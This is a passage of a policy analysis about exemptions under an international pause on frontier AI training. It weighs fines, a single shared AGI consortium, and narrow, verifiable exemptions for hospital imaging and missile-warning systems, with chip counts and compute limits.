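A panel can judge whether A's need is real, but charging A for the exemption shows how much A values it. As with escape clauses in trade agreements, the price must be neither trivial nor prohibitive.

Charging money may be a poor way to limit the use of exemptions, because a defence ministry at war might disregard a sum that would matter to a company. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the US government fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost roughly $310 million, so a charge of $20 million a day would exceed the cost of the chips within 16 days.

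The parties could require A to give up computing power instead of paying a fine. For every exempt chip A ran beyond its allowance, it might have to seal two others under B's inspection. A could also be required to do safety research, which would benefit B, whereas a fine would only hurt A. Gan finds that if both countries do matching safety research and can verify it, cooperation remains possible for 25.5 months instead of 18.9.

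Charging for the use of exempt chips would not let B know what they are computing. It would also be wrong to charge for uses that make both sides safer, such as missile warning, because B does not want A to economise on them. A charge on hospitals would fall on patients. A price makes more sense for emergency use above an agreed limit.

### One shared project

A and B could give up their separate exemptions for frontier development and share one. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed an international laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban training above a suggested limit of 10^24 operations everywhere else. Work on narrow AI could continue outside the laboratory.

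The consortium would first try to build provably safe models as capable as existing ones, and only then slowly make them more capable. If it could not prove a model was safe, it would stop and wait for new evidence. *Taking control* (2023) argues that a global cap on computing would let the consortium do this without being drawn into a race.

One shared project would make cheating easier to identify. B would not have to work out whether A's large training run was for defence or medicine, because any such run outside the consortium would break the rules. B's own scientists would also work inside the laboratory.

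A system that is too dangerous for states to build does not become safe because a consortium builds it. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including international bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. Yudkowsky's claim that such a system has no true owner applies to a consortium as much as to an army. Hausenloy and colleagues can reply that a laboratory without competitors is more likely to stop when something goes wrong. This is a real advantage, but it is of little use unless the consortium recognises the danger in time. Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored project as one possible condition for eventually lifting the halt they propose, alongside a safety field with years of proven success.

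*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent tyranny, and giving a single laboratory a monopoly on the world's best AI would concentrate power further. Plan A would avoid this monopoly by having "multiple companies across multiple countries" advance slowly, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), but each company would need monitoring. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that broad membership conflicts with secrecy and that a single laboratory might make slower progress on safety. They leave aside whether states would agree to their own plan.

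The consortium could replace national exemptions for frontier research, but country A would still need one for missile warning. The consortium would not run A's air defences, because A would have to hand over its radar data to a project where country B's scientists work.

### What A could keep

A's hospital software is the easier case. If a program can only find tumours in scans, the suspension can exempt it permanently, as long as the rule describes what the program does and not who owns it. "Medical image models that cannot generate text or code" is much safer wording than "hospital AI". A would still need a national limit on the chips involved. A thousand hospitals with four H100s each have 4,000 in total, which could pass 10^24 operations in about a week if A linked them efficiently. Capping the connections between sites would help, although *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements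 About AI Development* identifies numerous drawbacks to such limits.

If the intensive-care monitor turns out to run on a frontier model, the hospitals could switch to an older listed model and keep it for a year while they hired nurses and tested a narrower program. The exemption would shrink every six months, and observers from outside the hospital would attend the tests.

Missile warning needs tighter limits. A's site could hold about 7,700 chips, enough to pass 10^24 operations in four days. If the model only reads radar signals, 150 chips may well be enough to run it. They would take about 195 days to reach 10^24 operations, slightly longer than the 180 days B needs to detect a violation and respond. A would move those 150 chips to a separate building and let B seal the rest. If A insisted it needed thousands, it would have to justify the number with usage figures or accept constant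 inspection.

Retraining would have its own limit of 10^22 operations, which 150 chips could perform in about two days. The limit would have to apply to the total retraining of the model in a year, since a hundred runs of that size add up to 10^24 operations. In an emergency, A could exceed the limit immediately, but would have to notify B, seal additional chips and submit the new model for review.

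| A's system | What A may keep | What B can check | What B cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan reading | The narrow program, with no end date | The listed version and the number of chips | Patients' scans |
| Intensive-care monitoring on a frontier model | An older model for one year | The version, the budget for a replacement and the results of trials | Most individual requests |
| Missile warning | One narrow model on 150 chips, reviewed yearly | The chips, their connections and the model's fingerprint | Radar data and the missiles the model misses |
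| Retraining for missile warning | Up to 10^22 operations a year | The amount of computation and each new fingerprint | What the new data taught the model |
| A frontier model that advises the warning officers | Nothing | Whether its chips are off | Any copy on a small hidden cluster |

A's generals may object most to losing the frontier model that advises the warning officers. The model might help the officers recognise a false alarm, which would make B safer too. But A could also use it to plan an attack, and B cannot check every request without reading A's secrets. The officers could instead use an older listed model, running on chips that count towards the 150.
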